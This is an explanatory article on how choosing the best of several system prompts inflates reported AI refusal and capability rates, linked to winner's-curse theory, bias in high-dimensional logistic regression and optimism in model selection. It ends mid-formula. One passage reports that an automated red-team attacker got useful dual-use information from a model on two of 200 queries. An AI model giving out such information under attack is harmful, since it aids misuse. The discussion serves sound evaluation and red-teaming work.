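# Optimism in reported AI safety and capability rates after the best prompts are selected: what high-dimensional regression shows, and which corrections work

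## How can an accurately counted safety rate still be too good?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that responds to text with text. Before releasing a model, a developer usually measures how often it behaves as intended. In a safety test, the developer sends the model harmful requests, such as asking for help making a weapon, and counts the refusals. In a capability test, the developer sends it problems and counts the correct solutions. Each request or problem is an item, and the reported rate is the share of items on which the model behaved as intended. Companies publish these rates when they release a model, and public leaderboards use them to rank models.

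A rate describes a model together with its instructions. Most products start every conversation with a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions from the developer, and its wording can change the rate substantially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless-response rate of 94.67% on single harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with the prompt used on claude.ai. Failures drop from about 5.3% to about 0.5%. Anthropic does not describe choosing this prompt by comparing the scores of several. But because wording can matter this much, a developer has good reason to try many prompts and keep the one that scores best. If the developer then publishes that prompt's score, it will be too high on average, even if every response was counted correctly.

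### One prompt, fixed in advance

In the case where nothing goes wrong, a developer writes one system prompt, draws n harmful requests from some large source, and counts refusals. The fresh-data rate, r, is the refusal rate that the same model and prompt would reach on new requests from the same source. The developer cannot observe r, but the sample proportion, which is the share of the n requests that were refused, estimates it.

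That estimate is unbiased. Each request has probability r of ending in a refusal, so the average of n such outcomes is also r in expectation. Any one test may land high or low, but over many repetitions with fresh requests the errors cancel. Their typical size is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for yes-or-no scores as

√( r(1 − r) / n ),

with the observed share standing in for the unknown r. For a true refusal rate of 95% and 200 requests this comes to √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.0154, or 1.54 percentage points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, here about 3 points. Halving the error takes four times as many requests.

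The formula assumes that the developer draws the items independently. If the items come in related groups, such as one question translated into ten languages, the real error is larger. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that it was about three times the formula's figure.

All of this assumes that the reader cares about requests beyond the 200 in the test. A February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A model that refused 195 of 200 requests refused 97.5% of them, however the developer arrived at the prompt. That figure can mislead when someone reads it as a forecast for other people's requests, as nearly everyone does.

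### Twenty prompts, one winner

Suppose the developer now writes 20 candidate prompts and scores each on the same 200 harmful requests. Suppose also that the wording makes no difference, so every candidate has a true refusal rate of 95%, and that the candidates' errors are independent. Each candidate should fail on 10 requests, give or take about 3. Some will fail on 12 or 13 and some on 6 or 7. The developer publishes the score of the candidate with the fewest failures.

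The exact average follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures. A single prompt fails on at least 5 of the 200 requests with probability 0.974. The winner has the fewest failures, so it has at least 5 only if all twenty prompts do, and the probability of that is 0.974 to the twentieth power, about 0.585. Adding up the corresponding probabilities for at least 1 failure, at least 2, and so on gives the winner's expected number of failures, 4.7. The winner's measured refusal rate is therefore about 97.6% on average, although it would refuse 95% of new requests.

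| Failures in 200 requests | Reported refusal rate | Probability for one prompt fixed in advance | Probability for the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 98.5% or more | 1% | 17% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 2% | 25% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 4% | 31% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 6% | 20% |
| 7 or more | 96.5% or less | 88% | 7% |

Failures matter most for safety, and the reported failure rate of 2.4% is less than half the true rate of 5%, even though the gap is only 2.6 points. Someone who expects 10,000 harmful requests would plan for about 240 harmful answers and get about 500.

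The usual error bar doesn't correct for this. If the winner has 5 failures, the formula above gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval from 95.3% to 99.7%, which excludes the true rate. The interval also excludes the true rate when the winner has fewer failures, so it misses 72% of the time instead of about 5%. This happens because the formula applies only to a prompt that the developer picked without looking at the scores.

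Each score is counted correctly. The average of all 20 scores is an unbiased estimate of the 95% rate, and so is the score of any prompt the developer names beforehand. The bias comes from choosing the best score to report, because a prompt that got lucky on these 200 requests is more likely to win. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) points out that the best observed score tends to be too high even when the developer changes only the instructions and leaves the model's parameters frozen.

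Statisticians use the term "optimism" for the expected amount by which such a score exceeds the rate on fresh data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. They call the gap "inflation" and measure it as the score on the items used for choosing minus the accuracy on held-out items, which played no part in the choice.

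The example leaves out two facts that reduce the bias. Real candidates differ in quality, and their chance errors are partly shared because they are tested on the same requests. But the example's scale is ordinary or even generous. *ESPO* (2026), a prompt-optimization method, includes a step that picks from about 10 candidates using 30 validation items, and warns that a candidate may rank first "due to favorable noise rather than true quality". With 30 items and a true rate of 95%, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

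### Older names for the effect

Economists call a version of this problem in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for something worth the same to any of them, each bids on its own noisy estimate, and the highest estimate tends to win. Charness and Levin describe the resulting systematic overbidding, at an expected loss, as one of the most robust findings about such auctions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note that the idea later became familiar in genetics and clinical trials, and apply it to leaderboards of language models. They write that each model's score is unbiased on its own, but that sorting the scores adds an error "that no single-model standard error can capture". They estimate this error at 0.9 points for the two models tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks.

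Part of the winner's curse in auctions comes from how people behave, since a bidder who understood the problem would bid less. The developer with 20 prompts has no rivals and makes no mistake in taking the top scorer, which is as good a choice as any. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) therefore describes a closer case, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate, and is then disappointed by its actual value. With three equally good options and independent normal errors of equal standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. For three equally good prompts tested on 200 requests, that would be roughly 1.3 percentage points.

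Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, but by less than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that article, replaced figures that a faulty simulation had produced. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. It falls to 0.07 only when the true values lie three standard deviations apart.

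### Choosing a prompt, choosing what to publish

A developer can also select after fixing the prompt, by running it on several test sets and publishing only the favorable results. People call both practices cherry-picking, but they mislead in different ways and need different remedies.

Suppose a prompt has true refusal rates of 91%, 93%, 95%, 97% and 99% on five kinds of harmful request, and the developer publishes only the result for the fifth kind. Testing on new requests of that kind would give about the same rate, apart from a little luck in the selection. The published rate is misleading because users also send the other four kinds, and the model refuses only 95% of requests when all five are equally common. Readers need the other four results, which a correction for noise can't supply.

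Choosing a prompt is easier to defend, because the developer deploys the prompt it chose. If that prompt is better than the others, users get the benefit, and only the part of its score that came from luck disappears on new requests. At best, a statistical correction can remove that part from the reported score.

Outsiders have trouble documenting the suppression of whole test sets. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes a milder complaint, about emphasis. It accepts that Anthropic disclosed weaker results on self-harm and on prompt injection (malicious text that changes what a model was told to do), but objects that Anthropic did so quietly, "beneath a reassuring headline". In the system card, Anthropic wrote that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with problems in the self-harm and child-safety results. Revising a prompt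 after seeing weak results is sensible, and it biases the next published rate only if that rate is computed on the same items that guided the revision.

### Three rates a reader may want

"How safe is it?" can refer to at least three numbers, and the winning score estimates none of them well.

A customer about to use the product wants to know the winner's fresh-data rate, which is how often this model, with this prompt, will refuse new requests like those in the test.

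Someone judging a procedure that a company will repeat for every new model wants an average over the whole procedure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the expected performance on fresh data if the developer reran the same tuning rule and deployed whatever it returned. The paper contrasts this with the retrospective question of which candidate happened to look best. The two questions coincide when nobody searches, but differ once the test items help to pick the prompt.

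In the running example, all candidates are equal, so the winner's true rate and the procedure's average are both 95%. Suppose instead that ten prompts have a true rate of 96% and ten have 94%. The winning score now averages 98.0%. A 96% prompt wins a little over nine times in ten, so the procedure's average is about 95.8%, but the one prompt that the developer ships refuses either 96% or 94% of new requests. A similar distinction arises in classical statistics. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation, which tests a predictive model on parts of the data held back in turn, estimates the average error over many possible training sets, not the error of the one model that the analyst fitted.

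A security reviewer wants to know the refusal rate under the worst prompt that a user could send, because attackers reword and retry requests until something works rather than drawing them at random. An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer, and a developer has to measure it by attacking the model. Anthropic reports such tests separately from its refusal rates. In one, an automated attacker built by the company Gray Swan tried to extract information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and got something useful on two, both dual-use. This result is only the worst that one attacker found. A better attacker could push the refusal rate lower, so such tests can show that a model is weak but cannot certify the worst case. Removing the optimism from the winning prompt's average score would not reveal the worst-case refusal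 rate either.

### The vocabulary of regression

The share of refusals is also the simplest example of a maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. If a model refuses 195 of 200 requests, the estimate is 97.5%, because that rate makes the count most probable. Statisticians use the same principle in regression, where they predict an outcome from input variables called covariates. For refusals, these might be the length, language and topic of each request. A single proportion estimated this way is unbiased, as shown above, but maximum likelihood tends to exaggerate the effects of covariates when an analyst fits many of them to few observations.

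Shrinkage, a common remedy for noisy estimates, pulls them toward a more stable value, such as the average of all candidates. Smith and Winkler's treatment of the optimizer's curse is a form of shrinkage. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), their article and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates related quantities together and lets each inform the others. For the 20 equal prompts, the developer should shrink every score all the way to the average, which is typically within about a third of a point of 95%, and report that average instead of 97.6%. With ten prompts at 96% and ten at 94%, the same correction would erase a real difference of two points. The developer sees only the scores and does not know which case applies.

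## How much does maximum likelihood exaggerate when many covariates are fitted?

To find out which harmful requests a model tends to refuse, an analyst can relate several covariates to refusal at once. The standard method for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. It treats the log-odds of the outcome as a weighted sum of the covariates:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here P is the probability of a refusal, and P / (1 − P) is the odds. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94, while 50% means log-odds of zero. Each coefficient β is how much one unit of its covariate adds to the log-odds. Analysts usually add an intercept, a constant that sets the overall rate, and estimate it and the coefficients by maximum likelihood.

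Textbook theory holds the number of covariates p fixed while the number of observations n grows. The estimates then centre on the true coefficients, and a standard formula gives their spread. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, instead let p and n grow together in a fixed ratio κ = p/n. This limit describes a study with 800 covariates and 4,000 observations much better, and it gives a different centre and spread for the estimates.

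### Estimates that centre on the wrong value

The theory depends only on κ and the signal strength γ, which is the standard deviation of the true log-odds across observations. The signal strength therefore measures how well the covariates together can predict the outcome. At γ² = 5, about 95% of observations have true probabilities between 1.1% and 98.9%. The theory holds γ fixed as covariates are added, so each covariate's effect gets smaller.

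In this setting each estimated coefficient behaves approximately like

α\* × (true coefficient) + σ\* × (standard normal noise).

The centring factor α\* would be 1 if the estimates were unbiased. It is greater than 1 whenever κ is positive and there is any signal, and it grows with κ and the signal strength. The spread σ\* also exceeds its classical value.

Sur and Candès checked this in simulations with n = 4,000, p = 800 and γ² = 5. The estimates centred on 1.499 times the truth, so a true coefficient of 10 came out at about 15 on average. Estimates for covariates with no effect centred on zero, but their standard deviation was about 4.75, where classical theory gives 2.66. As a result, tests at the nominal 5% level gave false positives for 10.8% of these covariates. The relative error was larger for stricter tests, with false positives at nearly 14 times the nominal rate when that rate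 was 0.01%. This does the most harm in fields such as genetics, where researchers test thousands of covariates and rely on very small p-values.

The table below compares two ratios with the classical limit, all at γ² = 5. The 10.8% comes from simulation, and the 7% and the last two rows come from the theory's formulas.

| | Classical theory (κ near 0) | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations per covariate | very many | 10 | 5 |
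| Centring factor α\* | 1 | 1.168 | 1.499 |
| Spread σ\* | 2.66 | 3.35 | 4.74 |
| False alarms in nominal 5% tests | 5% | 7% | 10.8% |
| Median fitted probability where the truth is 95% | 95% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Fitted probabilities below 1% or above 99% | 4% | 10% | 25% |

α\* and σ\* come from solving three equations with a third unknown, λ, which measures how strongly a single observation can move the fit toward its own outcome. One equation links λ to κ by requiring the observations' effects on their own fitted values to add up to the number of covariates. Another requires the errors remaining after the fit to be uncorrelated with the true log-odds, since otherwise scaling all the coefficients up or down together could improve the fit. The last sets σ\* from the typical size of those errors. The equations must be solved together by computer, and their only inputs are κ and γ.

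The exaggeration is a form of overfitting. With many covariates, a model can fit the observed outcomes too closely, which in logistic regression enlarges the coefficients and makes the fitted probabilities more extreme than the true ones. By contrast, Sur and Candès note that earlier work on linear models with p comparable to n found extra variance but no bias. Whether many covariates exaggerate effects therefore also depends on the form of the model.

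### Fitted probabilities move toward 0 and 1

Exaggerated coefficients produce overconfident predictions. Suppose a request has a true refusal probability of 95%, or log-odds of 2.94. At κ = 0.2, the fitted log-odds are 4.41 on average, which corresponds to a probability of 98.8%. An analyst using the fitted model would expect the request to get through about once in 80 attempts, when the true frequency is once in 20. The same exaggeration turns a true probability of 5% into 1.2%.

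Noise spreads the predictions further. The fitted log-odds for such a request have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so roughly two thirds of fits would give it a refusal probability between 91% and 99.9%. Across all observations, the variance of the fitted log-odds is 15.7, compared with 5 for the true log-odds. As a result, a quarter of the fitted probabilities in the table's last column are below 1% or above 99%, but only 4% of the true ones are.

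The model can still classify reasonably well. In *SLOE*, Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 covariates. The fitted model classified 70% of new outcomes correctly, compared with 77% for the best possible rule. The exaggeration itself doesn't reduce accuracy, because multiplying all log-odds by the same positive factor never moves a probability across 50%. The seven-point gap comes from noise in the estimated coefficients. Someone who checks only accuracy can easily miss how unreliable the probabilities are.

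### Ten observations per covariate

At ten observations per covariate, a common rule of thumb for safe logistic regression, maximum likelihood still inflates effects by 17% when γ² = 5.

More data doesn't reduce the exaggeration if the number of covariates grows in proportion. Sur and Candès ran 68,000 simulations at each of three sample sizes, keeping κ at 0.1. The measured factor was 1.170 with 2,000 observations, 1.169 with 4,000, and 1.168 with 8,000. Statisticians had long known that maximum likelihood is biased in small samples, but they had developed corrections on the assumption that the bias disappears as n grows, whereas here it settles at a fixed value.

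Many textbooks state the rule more strictly, as ten *events* per covariate, counting only the rarer outcome. When the two outcomes are equally common, this means 20 observations per covariate, or κ = 0.05. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that standard 90% confidence intervals for predicted probabilities start to miss the true probability too often when κ is just above 0.05, at every signal strength they tried. The strict rule is much better than the loose one, but it leaves no margin. No fixed ratio can work in general, because the bias also depends on γ, which the analyst doesn't know before fitting.

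### When no finite estimate exists

Maximum likelihood also fails outright when the data are separated, meaning that some weighted sum of the covariates is positive for every refused request and negative for every answered one. Doubling all the weights then makes every observed outcome more probable, however large the weights already are, so no finite set of coefficients is best.

Candès and Sur (2018) showed in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that, in large samples, a finite estimate almost always exists when κ, the ratio of covariates to observations, is below a sharp threshold, and almost never exists above it. If the covariates have no effect and the two outcomes are equally common, the threshold is κ = 1/2, a result that goes back to Thomas Cover's work in the 1960s. The threshold falls toward zero as the signal grows, so at any ratio, a strong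 enough signal will separate the data.

Lopsided outcomes lower the boundary too. For covariates with no effect, it equals the minimum over t of

E[ (tY − Z)₊² ],

where Y is 1 for a refusal and −1 for an answer, Z is an independent standard normal variable, and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. At a rate of 90% this gives 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 observations, Candès and Sur found a finite estimate every time when κ was below 0.24 and never when it was above 0.28.

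At a refusal rate of 95%, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.164, or 33 covariates for 200 requests. An analyst who recorded 40 irrelevant features of each request would usually find some combination of them that perfectly separates the ten or so failures from the refusals. The transition is more gradual in a sample this small, but a test set still contains little information about failures when nearly every request is refused.

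### Dividing the exaggeration out

Below the boundary, the estimates are simple to correct in principle: every coefficient has the same centring factor, α\*, so the analyst divides every estimate by it. In the example with κ = 0.2, this makes the coefficients nearly unbiased and centres the fitted probabilities on the true ones again. It also reduces the noise from 4.74 to 3.16, but that is still more than the 2.66 of classical theory, so confidence intervals and tests need to use the larger spread. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without a covariate, needs a similar adjustment. With that adjustment, nominal 5% tests at κ = 0.1 raised false alarms 5.0% of the time.

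α\* is difficult to estimate because it depends on γ, which depends on the unknown true coefficients. Sur and Candès estimate γ with a method called ProbeFrontier. The analyst draws smaller and smaller random subsets of the data, which raises κ without changing γ, and checks each subset for separation. The κ at which half the subsets are separated marks the boundary, and the boundary formula then gives γ. For the data set with a true factor of 1.499, the resulting estimate was 1.511. The method requires solving many optimization problems, one for each check.

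SLOE, the method of Yadlowsky and colleagues, avoids the search. It estimates the variance of the *fitted* log-odds on new observations, written η², which is related to the unknown quantities by

η² = α\*²γ² + κσ\*².

Computing this variance from the observations used to fit the model would give a biased estimate, because the fit has adapted to them. The analyst could leave out one observation at a time, refit the model and predict the omitted one, but that takes n fits. SLOE approximates all n predictions from a single fit with an algebraic correction. It ran at least 10 times faster than ProbeFrontier, and about 100 times faster above 3,000 observations. Yadlowsky and colleagues proved that SLOE's estimate converges to the right value when the covariates are Gaussian.

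SLOE estimated the exaggeration at a factor of 1.40 in a well-known heart-disease data set, using 136 patients and 20 covariates. For one patient who did not have heart disease, the standard 90% interval for the probability of disease lay entirely above 99.8%. In a second application, with 1,855 genetic variants and 10,134 people, half of whom had glaucoma, the standard p-values for randomly chosen variants were too small. The corrected p-values were spread evenly, as they should be for variants with no effect.

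The original theory assumed independent covariates, which are rare in real data. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extended it to correlated Gaussian covariates. These can be rewritten as independent ones without changing any fitted probability, so the same α\* applies to every coefficient. Only the spread of the estimates differs, and it is larger for a covariate that the others predict well, because the data contain less separate information about it. In a simulation with 800 correlated covariates and 4,000 observations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 94.8% of the time, even with γ estimated from the data.

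### A penalty that keeps estimates finite

None of these corrections works beyond the boundary, where there is no estimate to divide. An older method, proposed by David Firth in 1993, does give an estimate there. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood, based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard Bayesian prior. The penalty is half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. This determinant shrinks toward zero as the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the penalty stops the coefficients from growing without limit. The estimates are finite whenever no covariate is an exact linear combination of the others.

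Firth designed the penalty for models with few covariates, where it removes most of the small-sample bias. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, tested it with many. They simulated 100 data sets of 2,000 observations for each of 100 combinations of κ, signal strength γ and intercept, and measured the slope of the penalized estimates against the true coefficients. In the 22 combinations where the maximum likelihood estimate is finite, the average slope was 1.016, so the penalty removed almost all of the exaggeration without requiring an estimate of γ.

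Beyond the boundary it overcorrects, in a way that turned out to be predictable. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz conjecture that the estimates there centre on the truth multiplied by approximately

κ^(−1.172) × γ^(−1.869) × γ₀^(0.817),

where γ₀ is the signal strength of the covariates alone and γ here also includes the intercept, through γ² = β₀² + γ₀². With 600 covariates, 2,000 observations, no intercept and γ = 8, the factor is about 0.46, so the penalized coefficients would be less than half their true size and the analyst would divide them by 0.46.

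This formula fitted the simulations closely and held up on new ones with correlated covariates, but nobody had derived it from theory. It describes the average over all coefficients, and near the boundary the error of individual estimates was about twice that of the best alternatives. To use the formula on real data, an analyst also needs γ, and the established ways of estimating γ work only when the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite.

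Computing time is no longer an obstacle to using the penalty. Sur and Candès reported run times of over two and a half hours with 400 covariates and 2,000 observations, and considered the penalty infeasible for large problems. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted 200 covariates to 1,000 observations in under three seconds. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz needed less than two minutes on average with up to 1,100 covariates.

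### What the theory assumes

The proofs require Gaussian covariates, but the results seem to hold more widely. Zhao and colleagues simulated genetic data in which each covariate is 0, 1 or 2. With 1,454 covariates and 5,000 observations, the corrected tests at the 5% level gave false positives 4.8% of the time. Simulations like this suggest that the covariates need light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Nobody has established exactly which distributions qualify.

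Zhao and colleagues also looked for the exaggeration in real data, using 4,898 Portuguese white wines with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. They fitted the model to small random subsets and compared the coefficient for volatile acidity with its value in the full data. The median estimate was 1.21 times the full-data value at κ = 0.10, 1.53 times at 0.18 and 1.71 times at 0.26. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the true coefficient is unknown and the smallest subsets had only about 42 wines, but the exaggeration grew with κ as predicted.

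The intercept is a harder problem for safety data, because a refusal rate of 95% requires a large one. Zhao and colleagues prove their theorems only for a negligible intercept and leave the general case as a conjecture. The formula for the Jeffreys penalty also becomes less accurate when the intercept accounts for more than about 70% of γ². At a refusal rate of 95% and γ₀ = 1.5, the intercept accounts for at least 79%.

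Recent work has partly closed this gap. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood*, studied a different penalty, which mixes each outcome with a prior guess. If the guess is 50% and has a weight of one tenth, a refusal counts as 0.95 and an answer as 0.05. Because no outcome then counts as certain, the coefficients stay finite. Their model had no intercept. Sterzinger (2026), in *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, added one, allowed prior guesses to differ between observations, and gave a way to estimate the unknown quantities. In simulations with κ = 0.2, a prior guess that pointed in roughly the right direction reduced the error of the uncorrected estimates, and a misleading one increased it. The proof does not extend to plain maximum likelihood, and it too requires Gaussian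 covariates. Two other papers from August 2026 study maximum likelihood itself. *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (2026) addresses the size of its error with Gaussian covariates, and *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (2026) addresses likelihood ratios.

All of these results also assume that the logistic model is correct, meaning that the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the recorded covariates. Zhao and colleagues list the effect of a wrong model among their open questions. The theory also treats the list of covariates as fixed in advance. If an analyst tries hundreds of covariates and fits only the 20 that look strongest, κ looks harmless, but dividing by the corresponding α\* would not remove the exaggeration caused by choosing them.

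## Is choosing the best prompt the same error as overfitting a regression?

Choosing a prompt by its score and overfitting a regression both use the same data twice, first to select the prompt or fit the regression and then to evaluate it. The same formula describes the resulting optimism in both cases, but the size of that optimism depends on different things. The dimension ratio κ governs how much regression coefficients are exaggerated, but it does not help predict how far a winning prompt's score is too high.

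### Optimism as a covariance

*How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) gives a regression example using a professional football player's field-goal attempts. Efron fitted a logistic regression with two parameters, an intercept and the effect of distance, to 100 kicks. The model mispredicted 31 of those same kicks, and Efron estimated that its optimism, the amount by which this 31% error rate was too low, was 1.2 points. When he fitted the model to a random 20 of the kicks, the error rate was 40% and the estimated optimism was 6.6 points.

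The general formula is easiest to derive for squared error. Suppose an analyst observes outcomes y₁, …, yₙ and a fitting method turns them into fitted values ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ. The training error is the sum of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)². The fair comparison is the sum of (yᵢ\* − ŷᵢ)², where each yᵢ\* is a new outcome with the same covariates. Expanding both squares gives terms in yᵢ² and ŷᵢ² that have the same expectation on each side and cancel. Only the cross terms differ, because the old outcome influenced the fitted value and the new one did not:

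E[ error on new outcomes ] − E[ training error ] = 2 Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

Each covariance measures how strongly an outcome affects its own fitted value. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) works through the simplest cases. If every fitted value is the average of n independent outcomes with variance σ², each outcome has weight 1/n in its own fitted value, so each covariance is σ²/n and the n covariances sum to σ². In least-squares regression with p covariates, they sum to pσ², so training error understates the total error on new outcomes by 2pσ². Statisticians call the sum of the covariances divided by σ² the degrees of freedom of the fitting method. For least squares, this is p, the number of coefficients.

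The plain average is an unbiased estimate of the true mean, but even it is optimistic in this sense, because the outcomes lie slightly closer to their own average than new outcomes would. So for one prompt fixed in advance, the measured refusal rate is right on average, but the scatter around it looks a little too small. Overfitting biases a measure of fit, which is not what developers publish as a safety rate.

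Efron also proved a version for yes-or-no outcomes. If πᵢ is the true probability of success in case i, and the error rate is the share of wrong predictions, its expected optimism is

(2/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) × [ P(predict success | case i succeeds) − P(predict success | case i fails) ].

The term in brackets is the effect of an outcome on its own prediction. The result holds even if the outcomes aren't independent. In a simulation with 20 observations and three coefficients, the fitted rule mispredicted on average 25.4% of the outcomes it was fitted to and 34.2% of new outcomes.

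### The same covariance for a winning prompt

Selection has a matching identity. Let Sₖ be the score of candidate k on the test items and rₖ its fresh-data rate. Let Wₖ equal 1 if candidate k wins and 0 if it doesn't. The developer publishes the sum of WₖSₖ, which is simply the winner's score, and users experience the sum of Wₖrₖ. The expected difference is the sum of E[ Wₖ(Sₖ − rₖ) ]. Because each score is unbiased for its own candidate, Sₖ − rₖ averages zero, and each of these expectations is a covariance:

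expected overstatement = Σₖ Cov(Wₖ, Sₖ).

The derivation holds for any selection rule, whether or not the candidates are equally good or their errors are correlated. If the developer names the prompt beforehand or picks it at random, Wₖ is unrelated to Sₖ and the covariances sum to zero. In the running example, each candidate is chosen one time in 20, and when it is chosen, its score averages 2.6 points above its true rate. Each covariance is therefore 0.13 points, and the 20 covariances sum to 2.6 points.

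The identity also breaks down by request. With a true refusal rate of r, each candidate's covariance is the average over the 200 requests of

r(1 − r) × [ P(k wins | k refuses the request) − P(k wins | k answers it) ].

This is Efron's expression with winning in place of a prediction of success. It lacks the factor of 2 because a refusal rate is a plain average, not a squared distance or a count of mispredictions. With 20 equally good prompts, a prompt that refuses a given request has a 5.1% chance of winning, and one that answers it has a 2.4% chance. One harmful answer roughly halves the chance that the developer publishes that prompt, and this dependence is the source of the whole bias.

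### What a search costs in regression

Choosing covariates is regression's version of choosing the best prompt. Best subset selection tries many sets of covariates, keeps the set that fits best, and estimates its coefficients by least squares. To measure how much of the resulting optimism comes from the search, Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, defines the search degrees of freedom of such a method as its total degrees of freedom minus the average number of covariates it keeps. In one simulation with 20 observations and 10 correlated covariates, best subset selection kept slightly fewer than three covariates on average but used about nine degrees of freedom, so the search accounted for roughly six of the nine.

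Choosing one prompt out of 20 is most like choosing the single best-fitting covariate out of 20 in a regression. Tibshirani cites a 1998 result by Ye for the case where the covariates are orthogonal and none has any effect. The degrees of freedom then equal the expected value of the largest of 20 independent squared standard normal variables, which is about 4.9. The final model has only one coefficient, so an analyst who counted coefficients would report one degree of freedom and miss about four fifths of the optimism.

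A search adds more optimism when the candidates perform about equally well. With 100 orthogonal covariates that have no effect, Tibshirani's formula gives a maximum of about 48 search degrees of freedom, reached when the method keeps about 32 covariates. If ten of the 100 have very strong effects and the method keeps ten, it finds the same ten every time, and the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. If it keeps only five on average, the search adds over 30, because many sets of five fit nearly equally well. Similarly, if one prompt is far better than the rest, a developer will choose it regardless of the noise, and its score will be nearly unbiased.

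Some methods search for covariates with no net increase in degrees of freedom. The lasso, which penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients, uses the data to decide which covariates to keep. Yet its degrees of freedom equal the average number kept, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients by just enough to offset the search. Tibshirani's definition of search degrees of freedom, the part due to choosing covariates, refits the chosen covariates by least squares. Wang and colleagues object that this measures the refitted model, which is a different method from the lasso. They propose a definition that uses the original fit throughout. It agrees with Tibshirani's for best subset selection and gives the lasso its own search degrees of freedom. The two definitions divide the lasso's total differently between searching and fitting, but the total optimism is the same under both.

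### Excess optimism

The closest formal link to prompt selection comes from *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016). Training error is too low on average, but adding 2σ² times the degrees of freedom gives an unbiased estimate for any one model, called Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE. If an analyst computes SURE for many models and picks the lowest, that value is again too low on average, for the same reason that the best of 20 prompt scores is too high. Tibshirani and Rosset define excess optimism as the expected error of the chosen model minus the expected value of its estimate.

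A developer choosing among finished prompts faces only this second gap. Nobody fitted the prompts to the test items, so each prompt's failure rate is unbiased before the choice. Tibshirani and Rosset point out that their main inequality needs only an unbiased estimate of each candidate's error, which held-out data provides. For failure rates, excess optimism is the expected amount by which the chosen prompt's measured rate falls below its true rate. If someone wrote the prompts while looking at the test items, both gaps are present.

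Their inequality bounds the expected error of the chosen candidate by the error of the best candidate plus the excess optimism. The same argument works for prompts. The highest score is on average at least as high as the best prompt's true rate, because that prompt's score is among those compared, and the chosen prompt's true rate can't exceed the best prompt's. So on average the highest score never understates the chosen prompt's true rate, and the loss from picking the wrong prompt is never larger than the overstatement. In the earlier example with ten prompts at 96% and ten at 94%, the overstatement is 2.2 points, and the loss from sometimes picking a 94% prompt is 0.2 points.

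Tibshirani and Rosset could not prove in general that excess optimism is never negative. In the problem they studied, the same data are used to fit each candidate and to choose among them, so a data-driven choice might beat the best fixed setting. Prompts written before the test don't have this complication, because the test data are used only to choose among them.

Choosing among many candidates need not produce a large bias. Tibshirani and Rosset show that choosing among infinitely many candidates adds at most two degrees of freedom if they differ only in how strongly they shrink all the estimates toward zero. When the candidates are nested sets of covariates, each containing the previous one, and no covariate has any effect, the search adds at most ten, however many sets there are. Neighbouring candidates make nearly the same errors, so the best of them has little chance to stand out by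 luck. Searching all subsets adds far more degrees of freedom. By Leo Breiman's rough calculation from 1992, it adds about 0.42 for every orthogonal covariate, again when none has any effect.

One part of the paper contained a mistake. Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found that its formula for choosing among subsets of covariates left out a term. The formula counted how closely the chosen model fits the noise. The missing term is the average product of the noise with the chosen model's fit to the true signal. It can be rewritten as

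(1/σ²) Σₛ Cov( 1{model s wins}, θ₀ᵀHₛZ ),

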